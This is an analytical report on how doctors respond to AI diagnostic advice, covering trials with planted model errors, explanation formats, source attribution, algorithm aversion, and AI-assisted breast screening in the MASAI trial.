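Doctors with the warning scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The scoring rules, reproduced on the trial-listing site Syfrah (2026), give up to 18 points for the leading diagnosis, 1 for each plausible candidate and up to 3 for the next steps. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the final diagnosis was worth only 2 points out of 19. The gain here is therefore more likely to reflect better diagnoses, not just fuller lists of evidence.

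However, the interval includes benefits too small to matter in practice. The trial tested both parts of the warning together, so most of the benefit may have come from either the light or the reminder that ChatGPT makes mistakes. The 7.6-point gain also covers all six cases, so some of it could come from doctors who trusted sound advice more because the light supported it. The second trial used a newer model and a different sample of doctors, so comparing its 7.6-point gain with the 14 points lost in the first trial does not show that the warning repairs half the damage.

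### When the checking models make the same mistake

GPT-5.1, one of the three models behind the light, also gave the advice. This may have done little harm in the trial, because the researchers had planted the errors. GPT-5.1 was rating mistakes it hadn't made, so it had a fair chance of detecting that the recommendation differed from what it would have written. When a model makes its own mistake, it is likely to rate that answer highly. The other two models may also rate it highly if the case is misleading or if all three were trained on texts containing the same error, and three ratings of 95% turn the light orange even when the recommendation is wrong.

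How much this matters depends on what doctors do when the light isn't red. Suppose that a model makes 100 mistakes and that doctors correct 40 of them without a warning. With the warning, they correct 60% of the mistakes marked red but only 10% of those marked orange, which they find fairly reassuring. If the checking models mark 80 of the mistakes red, doctors correct 48 of those and 2 of the rest, or 50 in all. If the checking models share more of the advising model's errors and mark only 40 red, doctors working at the same rates correct 24 and 6, or 30 in all, which is fewer than they would correct with no light. The planted errors in the trial probably resemble the first case more than the second.

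Agreement between models also makes people easier to mislead. In the quiz experiment *AI, Take the Wheel*, teams gave up correct answers far more often when two AI systems made the same mistake. A hospital could remove the most obvious overlap by excluding the adviser from the models that check it. It would have to test the light on mistakes that the adviser made by itself to find out how much overlap remained.

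### Whether explanations help doctors catch errors

Another common proposal is to make the model explain its reasoning so that the doctor can check it. The older evidence is discouraging. In a 2023 randomized experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), clinicians made less accurate diagnoses when given recommendations from systematically biased models, and adding visual explanations did not remove the effect. *AI Consilium* also describes work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which written explanations made physicians agree more with the proposed diagnoses, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

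*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a late 2025 experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, found that the form of the explanation makes a difference. The researchers gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Every case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without a language model. The others received GPT-4's advice in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

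| Format of GPT-4's advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no advice | How often they followed a correct diagnosis | How often they followed a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

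(The ranges in the last two columns cover cases in which the explanation was right and cases in which it was wrong. The 12.2-point gain is the only one that is statistically distinguishable from zero.)

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. Their figures support this when the reasoning is compared with a ranked list, but hardly when it is compared with a single diagnosis. Radiologists who read the reasoning followed a wrong diagnosis 30% of the time, compared with 25% to 31% for those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The reasoning group did better mainly because it received correct advice more often and followed it at least as readily.

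The researchers also compared the formats on only the cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or equally wrong in all three. On those cases, radiologists scored 96% with the list, 94% with the reasoning and 90% with the single diagnosis, so the advantage of step-by-step reasoning disappeared. Spitzer and colleagues reply that this comparison leaves out the cases where the advice made the most difference. Step-by-step reasoning still had the advantage in a separate analysis that kept every case and adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right.

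The poor results with the ranked list are harder to dismiss. Doctors are taught to consider several diagnoses, and a list should encourage that. In three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, the second was right. Radiologists still usually chose the wrong first entry. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, which discourages doctors from thinking of a sixth possibility. That can't explain why they passed over the second entry, so they may have treated the ranking itself as a recommendation. Everett and colleagues' system also gave doctors a ranked list of five.

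These results are based on only a few mistakes by the model. GPT-4 was wrong in five of the 20 cases when it gave a single diagnosis, seven when it gave a list and four when it gave its reasoning, and these weren't all the same cases. Some of the gap between 30% and 80% may therefore reflect how plausible particular wrong answers were. The radiologists rated all three formats about equally helpful, so a hospital would have learned little about which worked best by asking its doctors.

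### Answering first, time pressure and experience

In experiments published in 2021, Buçinca and colleagues reduced over-reliance by making people answer before they saw advice, but the experiments did not involve doctors working on real specimens. *Stuck on Suggestions* gives some idea of how much answering first protects specialists. The 28 participants, almost all of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. At least two weeks later, they estimated the same images again with a tool that showed its own percentage, the cells it had detected and an explanation of its prediction. The tool made genuine errors. Its developers had trained it on one set of breast-cancer images, and it was highly accurate on only about half of the images in the experiment.

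The percentage affects treatment because a genetic test of a tumour needs enough tumour cells to work. If a pathologist overestimates the percentage, the laboratory may test a sample with too little tumour and wrongly report that a mutation is absent. The study counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of a 25% threshold.

In 560 assisted estimates, participants followed the tool across the threshold 67 times. They moved from wrong to right 29 times and from right to wrong 38 times, so on this measure the tool did slightly more harm than good. Yet the estimates became more accurate overall, and without time pressure the average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. The average error can fall even as more estimates end up on the wrong side of the threshold, if the harmful changes happen near it.

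The 38 harmful changes are 7% of all the assisted estimates, which is the study's rate of automation bias. Earlier medical studies found rates of 6% to 11%. The 7% isn't comparable with the 29-point fall in Lahore, because it is a share of all the assisted estimates, including those for which the tool was right. It may also include some changes that the tool didn't cause. Pathologists often disagree about these percentages, and one who estimates 24% one week might estimate 27% two weeks later without any advice. No group made both estimates unaided, so it isn't clear how many of the 67 changes would have happened anyway.

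To create time pressure, the researchers gave participants a ten-second countdown for half of the images. Participants made 19 harmful changes with the countdown and 19 without it, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth with the countdown (by 27.8 percentage points on average, compared with 19.4). The researchers think this may be because participants gave the tool's advice more weight when rushed. A pathologist with a long queue faces a different kind of time pressure and can at least choose which samples to spend more time on.

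More experienced participants relied on the tool less. Across four experience bands, from under 5 years to over 15, reliance was 0.06 lower with each step up on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference of 0.18 between the lowest band and the highest. Participants who were more confident in their unaided estimates also relied on the tool slightly less.

This helps only if experienced people ignore bad advice more than good advice, and the experience analysis doesn't separate the two. More broadly, the researchers observed that pathologists were reluctant to accept a suggestion that contradicted their first estimate, whether or not the suggestion was right. Such reluctance preserves wrong first estimates as well as correct ones. Participants relied less on the tool's poorer predictions than on its better ones, so they had some ability to tell them apart, but the poorer predictions still influenced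 their estimates.

A hospital that encourages its senior staff to be sceptical so that they catch more errors also needs to know how many good suggestions they reject. A log of accepted errors doesn't include those rejections.

### From planted errors to ordinary practice

Planting errors is the most direct way to measure how often doctors correct them, because the researchers know where the errors are and can show the same ones to every doctor. In a hospital, the correct diagnosis may emerge months later or never. But in a trial with planted errors, the researchers also choose how often errors occur. Half of the recommendations were wrong for the Lahore doctors who received planted errors, and a hospital would presumably not keep a tool with that error rate. In a mammography experiment that *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, 12 of 40 were wrong.

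Given the Lahore result, the model could be harmful or very useful, depending on how often its recommendations are wrong. A wrong recommendation is estimated to lower doctors' accuracy by 29 points compared with a right one. If half of the recommendations are wrong, the errors lower average accuracy by about 14 points, so doctors given correct advice must outscore unaided doctors by more than that for the model to be worth using. If 5% are wrong, they need to outscore them by only about 1.4 points.

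The 29-point figure might be different in routine practice. Parasuraman and Manzey's review suggests that people check automation less when they trust it and have other work to do. A doctor who has seen 200 good recommendations in a row may read the next one less carefully than a volunteer in a 75-minute test. But a busy doctor may not open the recommendation at all. The Lahore trials can't show which effect is larger because they lasted a single session.

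The Lahore researchers planted errors that trained doctors should be able to recognise, but a model's own errors may cluster in cases that doctors also find hard. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without a model whose errors were not planted. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and in 93 of those the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the model's wrong one. This is weaker evidence of automation bias than it appears, because in 81 of the 93 the pathologist had also been wrong without the model. The other 12 readings went from right to wrong, while 477 readings in the whole trial went from wrong to right.

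Pathologists working alone were wrong in at least two thirds of the cases the model got wrong, compared with at most 18% of all cases. They could seldom have corrected the model, because they found the same samples difficult. Counting only the 12 reversals would still understate the model's harm. When it repeats a pathologist's mistake, it may remove the doubt that would have led to a second opinion. An earlier pathology study, described in *What's the Difference?* (2026), found that matching advice reinforced pathologists' flawed estimates, an effect its researchers call "false confirmation". Surprisingly, time pressure weakened the effect. A trial that plants errors in cases doctors can solve will largely miss this problem, and so will a warning light if the checking models tend to fail on the same cases.

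Evidence from real consultations is reassuring but weak. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested PreA, a chatbot whose assessments doctors could use in specialist care. To check whether doctors had copied these assessments into their notes, the researchers compared notes written with and without PreA's help. A classifier could barely tell them apart, and diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The researchers regard this as compelling evidence that doctors did not adopt the assessments directly. It does make wholesale copying unlikely, but a comparison of whole groups of notes could easily miss a doctor who accepted one wrong diagnosis in fifty. The results would also look much the same if doctors had ignored the chatbot when it was right.

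## The same advice attributed to a model or to an expert

In the Lahore trials, wrong advice from ChatGPT led trained doctors to wrong diagnoses. The trials did not include doctors who got the same wrong advice from a colleague, so the cause may have been the advice itself rather than its source. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, separated these possibilities by giving physicians identical advice on chest X-rays and changing only its stated source.

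Experiments of this kind may measure how much people say they trust a source, usually with a rating, or how much they rely on it. Neither measure shows how much they should rely on it, which depends on how often the source is right and how often people would be right without it. For example, a doctor might rate a tool poorly but follow it in nine cases out of ten, when following it in only seven would be justified.

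### Advice from CHEST-AI and from Dr. S. Johnson

The participants were 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each worked through eight cases online. A case consisted of an X-ray, a short clinical history and a proposed diagnosis with supporting findings. The diagnosis was right in six cases and wrong in two, and the researchers randomly varied which two were wrong.

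Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from CHEST-AI, a deep-learning model, and others that it came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. They described both sources as having a performance record "on par with experts in the field". Participants used seven-point scales to rate whether they agreed with the findings, found them useful, trusted the source and would consult it again. They also accepted the proposed diagnosis, accepted it with a slight modification, or rejected it and wrote another.

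| | Radiologists | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| How much higher they rated advice labelled as human | 0.53 points (p = 0.001) | 0.22 points (p = 0.17) |
| How much lower they rated wrong advice than right advice | 1.00 points | 0.40 points |
| How much more accurate they were with right advice than with wrong | 40 points | 38 points |
| Effect of the label on their accuracy | not significant (p = 0.18) | not significant (p = 0.08) |
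| Followed both pieces of wrong advice | 28% | 42% |
| Rejected both pieces of wrong advice | 28% | 17% |

Radiologists thought less of the advice when they believed a machine had produced it, while the other physicians made no clear distinction. Neither group's accuracy differed significantly depending on whether the advice was attributed to a model or to an expert, though the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest effect. But in the statistical model, whether the advice was correct mattered at least six times as much as its stated source.

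Accuracy in this experiment measures reliance on the advice. Participants scored by accepting right advice or rejecting wrong advice, even if the alternative they wrote was also wrong. The bottom two rows of the table imply that radiologists followed wrong advice about 50% of the time and the other physicians about 62%. Adding the 40-point and 38-point gaps to each group's accuracy on wrong advice shows that radiologists accepted roughly 90% of the right advice and the other physicians roughly 75%.

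The advice was right in 75% of cases. On these figures, the radiologists' final answers were right in about 80%, so their review improved on the advice. The other physicians' final answers were right in about 66%, so they would have done better by accepting all of it. They followed too much of the wrong advice and too little of the right advice. An average measure of their trust in the source would not show this.

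Gaube and colleagues' results give little evidence that susceptibility to wrong advice is a trait, although they call physicians who followed both pieces of wrong advice "susceptible". If every radiologist had an even chance of following each piece, a quarter would follow both and a quarter would reject both. The observed shares were 28% and 28%. If the other physicians each had a 62% chance, 39% would follow both and 14% would reject both, close to the observed 42% and 17%. None of the personal characteristics measured significantly predicted susceptibility either. To identify doctors who are prone to following wrong advice, a hospital would need to test each one on far more than two pieces of it.

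### Why a lower rating need not reduce reliance

Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to affect decisions. Suppose a radiologist accepts a diagnosis whenever she thinks it is more likely right than wrong. After looking at the X-ray, she thinks a diagnosis from Dr. Johnson is 85% likely to be right, and the same diagnosis from CHEST-AI 75%. She accepts both, though she rates the CHEST-AI diagnosis lower. The label changes her decision only when she is already close to 50%, which may not be true in most cases.

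They also suggest that the ratings may not reflect real attitudes, or that participants may have given answers they thought would look good. A radiologist loses nothing by giving an AI system a low rating in a survey, but one who rejects a diagnosis has to find a better one.

Anchoring would produce the same pattern because it doesn't depend on trust, as the sentencing experiment with dice showed. A doctor who sees a diagnosis and its supporting findings on the screen tends to look for those findings. Gaube and colleagues point out that doctors usually ask a colleague after reviewing the case themselves. Here the advice arrived with the case, so both groups effectively worked in AI-first order, including the one told that the advice came from "Dr. Johnson."

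The radiologists rated wrong advice a full point lower than right advice, about twice the effect of the label, and physicians in both groups were less confident in their wrong diagnoses than in their right ones. They still followed the wrong advice half the time. Their low ratings and low confidence might therefore be more useful for deciding when to get a second reading than for predicting whether they would resist the advice.

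The experiment took 10 to 15 minutes and offered entry to a raffle, and most participants were early in their careers, so real reading rooms may differ. In labelling the advice, the researchers also told everyone that its source was as good as an expert, which removed the best reason for treating the sources differently. A doctor who knew that one source made more mistakes might well follow it less. Still, because participants' ratings did not match their behaviour, a survey in which child-protection staff say they distrust a risk score cannot establish how much the score affects their decisions.

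### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Before Gaube and colleagues' experiment, psychologists had reported two findings that seem to conflict. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people avoid a statistical model after seeing it make mistakes. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people follow advice more when they think it comes from an algorithm.

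In the first of Dietvorst and colleagues' five studies, 361 people acted as university admissions officers and forecast how well business students had done. A statistical model made forecasts from the same application data. Some participants then saw how 15 of the model's forecasts had turned out, some saw how 15 of their own had, some saw both and some saw neither. They then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for another ten students.

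People who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it, even though it forecast more accurately than they did. Human forecasts had 15% to 29% more error than the model's in the student task, and nearly twice as much error in a task that involved ranking American states by airline passengers. Across the five studies, 83% of participants who saw both sets of results saw the model do better. Seeing the model's errors consistently reduced confidence in it, but seeing the larger human errors hardly affected confidence in the human.

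Logg and colleagues asked people for an estimate, gave them advice and let them revise. They calculated the weight on advice as the distance a person moved divided by the distance to the advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight people give to advice can be measured by how far they move toward it, as a fraction of the distance between their first guess and the advice. Someone who guesses that a man weighs 140 pounds, gets advice of 163 and moves to 150 gives the advice a weight of 10/23, or 0.43. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph and all got the advice "163 pounds", one pound below the truth. They gave the advice an average weight of 0.45 when told it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when told it came from other people. The result also held for forecasts of song rankings and of romantic attraction.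 Researchers in the field who were asked to predict the attraction result expected the opposite.

The main difference is that Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm fail. The control groups in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies hadn't either, and they weren't averse to the model. When Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without showing anyone past results, 88% of participants chose the model over another participant, but only 66% chose it when the alternative was their own forecast. Some of what looks like distrust of algorithms is therefore a preference for one's own judgment, which also leads people to discount advice from humans.

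Logg and colleagues gave the same forecasting questions to 70 American national-security professionals and 301 members of the public. The public gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people, while the professionals gave little weight to either. After seeing the algorithm's advice, the professionals were less accurate than the public. They had answered before they saw any advice, whereas the radiologists in Gaube and colleagues' study had not. This difference may partly explain why the professionals discounted good advice and the radiologists followed bad advice, although the tasks were also very different.

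The kind of task also matters, though less predictably. Earlier studies found that people preferred their friends' recommendations to software's for books and jokes, which are matters of taste, but Logg and colleagues' participants favoured the algorithm even when predicting romantic attraction. Researchers at the University of Georgia found that people relied on algorithms more as tasks became harder. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* describes an explanation by Longoni and colleagues that, in medicine, people may fear that software overlooks what is unusual about them. Preferences also depend on which human the software is compared with. Logg and colleagues mostly compared the algorithm with other participants, and someone who prefers an algorithm to a stranger's guess can still prefer a doctor to an algorithm.

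Neither finding shows how much people should rely on the advice. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told 671 people that advice came either from one randomly chosen person or from an algorithm based on the estimates of 314 people. To be as accurate as possible, participants should have moved their estimates about halfway towards the person's and almost all the way towards the algorithm's. They moved 24% of the way towards the person's and 34% towards the algorithm's, so they underused the algorithm's advice by more, even though they relied on it more.

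### Language models against human experts

In Spatola's *Exploring the superiority of human expertise over algorithmic expertise* (2023), experiments on complex judgments found that human expertise influenced people more than algorithmic expertise did, though both affected people's confidence and their assessment of their own decisions. The stronger influence of human expertise seems to conflict with Gaube and colleagues' result, but their participants had a guarantee that the two sources performed equally well, while Spatola's may have assumed that the human was better. People also had less experience with language models at the time of Spatola's experiments, so the gap may have narrowed.

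More recent evidence on forecasting doesn't clearly show that people give more weight to human advice. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants revised their forecasts after receiving advice from one source. They gave an estimated weight of 0.65 to advice from an "enterprise" AI system, 0.55 to advice from a "personal" one, and 0.55 to advice from a human expert. The 95% confidence interval for the human expert, 0.37 to 0.71, includes the estimates for both AI systems.

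Studies of lay people often find differences in stated trust without matching differences in behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants discussed a donation with a language model or a human adviser. They rated the model as more rational, trustworthy and convincing, but final donations did not differ between the two groups, or from those of people who had received no advice. Gaube and colleagues found the opposite pattern in ratings, with participants rating the machine lower but relying on it to a similar degree. The donation study is weaker evidence about the effect of the source, because neither adviser measurably changed donations and so their influence can't be compared. Also, only 64% of the people advised by a human believed they were talking to one.

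*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared advice from GPT-4 with advice from the New York Times columnist who answers readers' moral dilemmas. The 187 participants, who included lay people, business students, scholars and clergy, rated the two about equally useful, and 57% preferred the model's advice in a direct choice. Nobody can say how much people should have relied on this advice, because moral dilemmas have no agreed answers to check it against.

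Most studies of patients still measure attitudes toward health advice, even though the advice can be checked for accuracy. In the survey experiment *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, people found advice more credible when it was attributed to a licensed nurse than to an AI source, but the label mattered less than whether the advice was intuitive. Second opinions may therefore fail to correct mistakes, because a correction is likely to seem counterintuitive to the person who made the mistake. In *Effect of Teledermatologist Supervision in AI Skin Cancer Apps on Patients' Trust*, trust averaged 77 when a dermatologist supervised the app's assessment and 66 for the app alone. Whether the extra trust is warranted depends on how many of the app's errors the dermatologist corrects, which patients rarely know.

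Professionals and novices may also make opposite mistakes. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, found that novices followed wrong suggestions too readily, while experts sometimes rejected right ones. Adding written reasoning to the suggestions made people accept more of them, whether right or wrong. In most conditions, people working with the AI were less accurate than the AI alone, which was right 80% of the time. Many of them would therefore have done better by relying on it more, unless they also needed to catch its worst mistakes.

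Spatola's other finding, that direct answers lead people to rely on a system and later miss its errors, complicates the evidence on algorithm aversion. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants lost confidence in the model because they saw the true result after each forecast. An office worker usually has to find mistakes alone. If months of good answers have made that worker less likely to notice a bad one, they won't see the errors that would reduce their trust. Spatola contrasts direct answers with formats that support deliberation, so a system that sets out the considerations before giving a verdict might do less damage. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) also report, in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, that people who have had AI help give up sooner and do worse when they work without it.

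### Knowing a model's mistakes as one knows a colleague's

A radiologist who has worked with a colleague for ten years may know that he reports too many lung nodules but seldom misses a fracture, so she checks the nodules he reports and accepts his readings for fractures. To trust a model in the same way, she needs to know its accuracy on each kind of case, not just its average, and she has to be able to tell which kind a case is before she knows the answer.

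Suppose a model reads 900 of 1,000 X-rays correctly. It makes 16 mistakes on 800 ordinary images and 84 on 200 images taken at the bedside with a portable machine. A radiologist who knows only that the model is 90% accurate has no reason to check one image more carefully than another. If she knows the split, she can accept the model's answers on the ordinary images and read the bedside ones without its advice. If she gets 80% of the bedside images right, the number of correct readings rises from 900 to 944 (784 + 160). If bedside images are as hard for her as for the model, she gains nothing by reading them herself, so she needs to know where her own mistakes overlap with the model's.

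That overlap appears in Gaube and colleagues' cases. Wrong advice was especially damaging when the abnormality was behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where radiologists often miss things. A model that did well in those areas could be worth following even if its overall accuracy were no better than the radiologists'.

The radiologist also needs to know which way the model tends to err, because a tool that reports too many fractures is more believable when it finds none. If it gives a confidence of 80%, she needs to know whether such answers are right about 80% of the time. She also needs to know what information it had. A colleague would mention that he hadn't seen last year's scan, but a model's answer may omit this.

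Doctors gain this knowledge slowly from personal experience. Twenty correct answers in a row on one kind of case are still compatible with an error rate of nearly 14%, and a doctor who never learns the final diagnosis can't tell whether the answers were correct. A software update may also suddenly change the system's strengths and weaknesses. Gaube and colleagues suggest using a set of test cases to show doctors these strengths and weaknesses before they use the system. Repeating the test after each update would deal with part of the problem.

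Dietvorst and colleagues' results suggest a danger in this, since people who saw a model's errors turned away from it altogether. But their participants saw only individual errors, with no account of where the model was strong or weak. *Knowing (Not) to Know* came closer to giving such an account by explaining a model's overall logic to participants. They became better at judging their own ability, delegated more decisions to the model, and chose better which ones to delegate. This happened mainly when the explanation showed that the model's logic differed from theirs. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* similarly argues that organisations benefit from AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. It adds that motivating people to stay vigilant costs more as errors become rarer.

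Trust in a colleague may rest on less knowledge than it seems to. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, whose work the British Psychological Society describes, argue that people wrongly believe they understand human decisions better than algorithmic ones. The radiologists who preferred Dr. Johnson's advice had read one sentence about the doctor, with no more information about the doctor's mistakes than the sentence about CHEST-AI had about the software's.

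## Breast screening in which software decides how many radiologists look

In European breast-screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In Germany, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, they read independently and may go through hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer. In Skåne, in southern Sweden, the second radiologist can see the first one's conclusion. A reading ends either in no suspicion of cancer or in a recall for further tests. Two radiologists reassess difficult cases at a consensus meeting.

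The second reading takes a lot of work for each extra cancer it finds. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or about one for every 2,300 second readings. Many countries are short of breast radiologists. Double reading also misses cancers, some of which doctors diagnose before the next screening. In 20% to 30% of these interval cancers, the earlier mammogram turns out to have shown highly suspicious signs.

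Software that scores a mammogram before anyone reads it can direct second readings to the women most likely to have cancer. The score mainly determines how many radiologists look at the mammogram, whereas the diagnoses in the previous sections were for a doctor to accept or reject.

### How a mammogram got one radiologist or two

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to standard double reading at four Swedish sites between April 2021 and December 2022. A computer assigned each examination to a group after the radiographer had taken the images, so neither the woman nor the radiographer knew which group she was in (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). The 16 radiologists did know, and they rolled a die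 before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read.

The software was Transpara, a deep-learning system that looks for suspicious areas in images. (It is not a language model.) In the software group, an examination went through these steps:

1. Transpara gave it a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. A score of 1 to 9 sent it to one radiologist, and a score of 10 sent it to two. About the highest 1% also carried a flag, and radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.
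3. The radiologist saw the score and read the images.
4. If the score was 8 or above, the radiologist then switched on marks around the suspicious areas.
5. The radiologist cleared the woman, recalled her or referred the case to a consensus meeting.

The radiologists therefore worked AI-first with the score and human-first with the marks. Lång and colleagues wanted the score to influence the reading. They reasoned that radiologists would recall fewer healthy women if they knew that cancer is rare among low scores, and would miss fewer tumours if they knew that it is common among high scores.

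Transpara never cleared or recalled anyone, and a radiologist read every mammogram. But about 92% of the women had no second reading because of their Transpara score, so an error in the score could still lead to a missed diagnosis.

### Which result answers which worry

The figures below cover 53,043 women in the software group and 52,872 in the double-reading group. The interval-cancer rates come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), and the other figures come from Hernström and colleagues.

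| Worry | Outcome | With software | Double reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer readings will find fewer cancers | Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Cancers missed at screening will appear later | Interval cancers | 1.55 per 1,000 | 1.76 per 1,000 |
| More healthy women will be called back | Recalls that found no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Screening will find harmless cancers | Lowest-grade ductal carcinoma in situ | 3 | 3 |
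| Radiologists reading alone will pass on more cases | Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| The programme needs too many radiologists | Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening in the software group took 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). Total recalls were also higher, at 1,110 compared with 1,027, and nearly all of the additional recalls led to a cancer diagnosis.

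The main outcome was interval cancers, because a higher detection rate may mean that radiologists are finding dangerous tumours earlier or that they are finding tumours that would never have caused trouble. The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower with the software, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This was enough to rule out an increase of more than 20%, as the researchers had set out to do, but not to demonstrate a reduction. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* nevertheless describes the result as a reduction.

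These rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the software group and 93 in the double-reading group. Screening with the software found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer interval cancers followed. Randomization should have given the two groups nearly the same number of tumours. Apart from any difference due to chance, the other 65 must be cancers that double reading would have found at a later screening or that would never have been detected.

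Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity, the share of all diagnosed cancers that screening found, rose from 73.8% (262 of about 355) to 80.5% (338 of about 420). Every additional cancer found at screening raises sensitivity, even a harmless one, so this increase can't settle the question either.

The types of cancer found are fairly reassuring. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, having grown into the surrounding tissue, and the slowest-growing in situ cancers did not increase. However, 33 of the additional invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive. If the software mostly brings diagnoses forward, women screened with it should have fewer cancers at their next screening.

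The trial tested the combined effect of the score, the marks and the instruction to recall the highest-risk women. No group had double reading with the marks, or single reading without them, so it isn't clear how much each part contributed to the gain. The readings also took place at one Swedish unit with mostly experienced radiologists, one make of mammography machine and one version of the software.

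### Where the second readings went

Lång and colleagues' analysis of the first 80,000 women breaks down the software group by score:

| Score | Radiologists | Women | Recalled | Cancers found | Women screened per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 259 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 181 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 416 | 208 | 14 |

(The software failed to score another 306 women, who had standard double reading.)

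Suppose second readings of all these mammograms would find 0.44 additional cancers per 1,000 women, as in the meta-analysis, and those cancers' scores are distributed like those in the table. Among 40,000 women, second readings would find 17.6 additional cancers, about 15 of them with a score of 10. A second radiologist would find those 15 by reading 2,875 mammograms, or one cancer for every 190 mammograms. The other 2.6 cancers would be spread over 36,815 mammograms, or one in 14,000. At 50 mammograms an hour, the rate Lång and colleagues assume, a radiologist would need about 280 hours to find one of these cancers.

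This calculation is biased in the software's favor because the table contains only cancers that somebody found. Women with a score of 10 had two readers, marks on the images and a warning that cancer was likely. Women with low scores had none of these, so more of their cancers may be missing from the table.

When the software gives a low score to a woman with cancer, one radiologist reads her mammogram, with the low score shown and no suspicious areas marked. The radiologist can still recall her, and six women with scores of 1 to 7 were diagnosed this way. Otherwise the cancer is found when it causes symptoms or at the next screening, usually 18 to 24 months later. Low scores are probably not rare among interval cancers. In earlier studies of the same version of Transpara, 87% to 90% of cancers found at screening had a score of 10, but only 45% of interval cancers did.

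A second radiologist would not have found all of the remaining cancers. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed the screening images of 46 women with interval cancers. Even knowing the outcome, they judged 19 of the examinations truly negative and classed only eight as clear misses. An AI model marked the correct location in 16 of the 46 and the wrong location in 11.

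### What a wrong category does to one reading

MASAI's results cover tens of thousands of women but don't show how a radiologist responds to a particular wrong suggestion. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) studied this in an earlier experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to categories in BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a category that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. According to Physician's Weekly (2023), the suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but wrong for 12 of the other 40.

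Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment* reports that moderately experienced radiologists chose the correct category only 24.8% of the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did best, at 45.5%, but that was still more than 36 points below their score with correct suggestions. Inexperienced radiologists were the most influenced by the suggestions, averaging 4.0 on the experiment's measure of bias, compared with 1.2 for the very experienced.

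The experiment compared wrong suggestions with right ones, not with unaided reading, and it did not test real software. A more recent study compared radiologists reading with and without AI, using 60 mammograms that included 14 cancers the AI had missed. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports that radiologists without the AI had 32% higher sensitivity on the missed cancers than those using it. Some radiologists would therefore have found these cancers if they had not seen the AI's answer.

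### How a better programme can contain worse readings

Both sets of results can be true. Suppose that 100 women have cancer and the software gives 80 of them a high score. Without the software, radiologists find 75% of the cancers in both groups, which is 60 of the 80 with high scores and 15 of the 20 with low scores. With the software, they find 90% of the cancers with high scores and 40% of those with low scores, or 72 and 8 respectively. The programme then finds 80 cancers instead of 75, even though radiologists find only about half as many of those with low scores.

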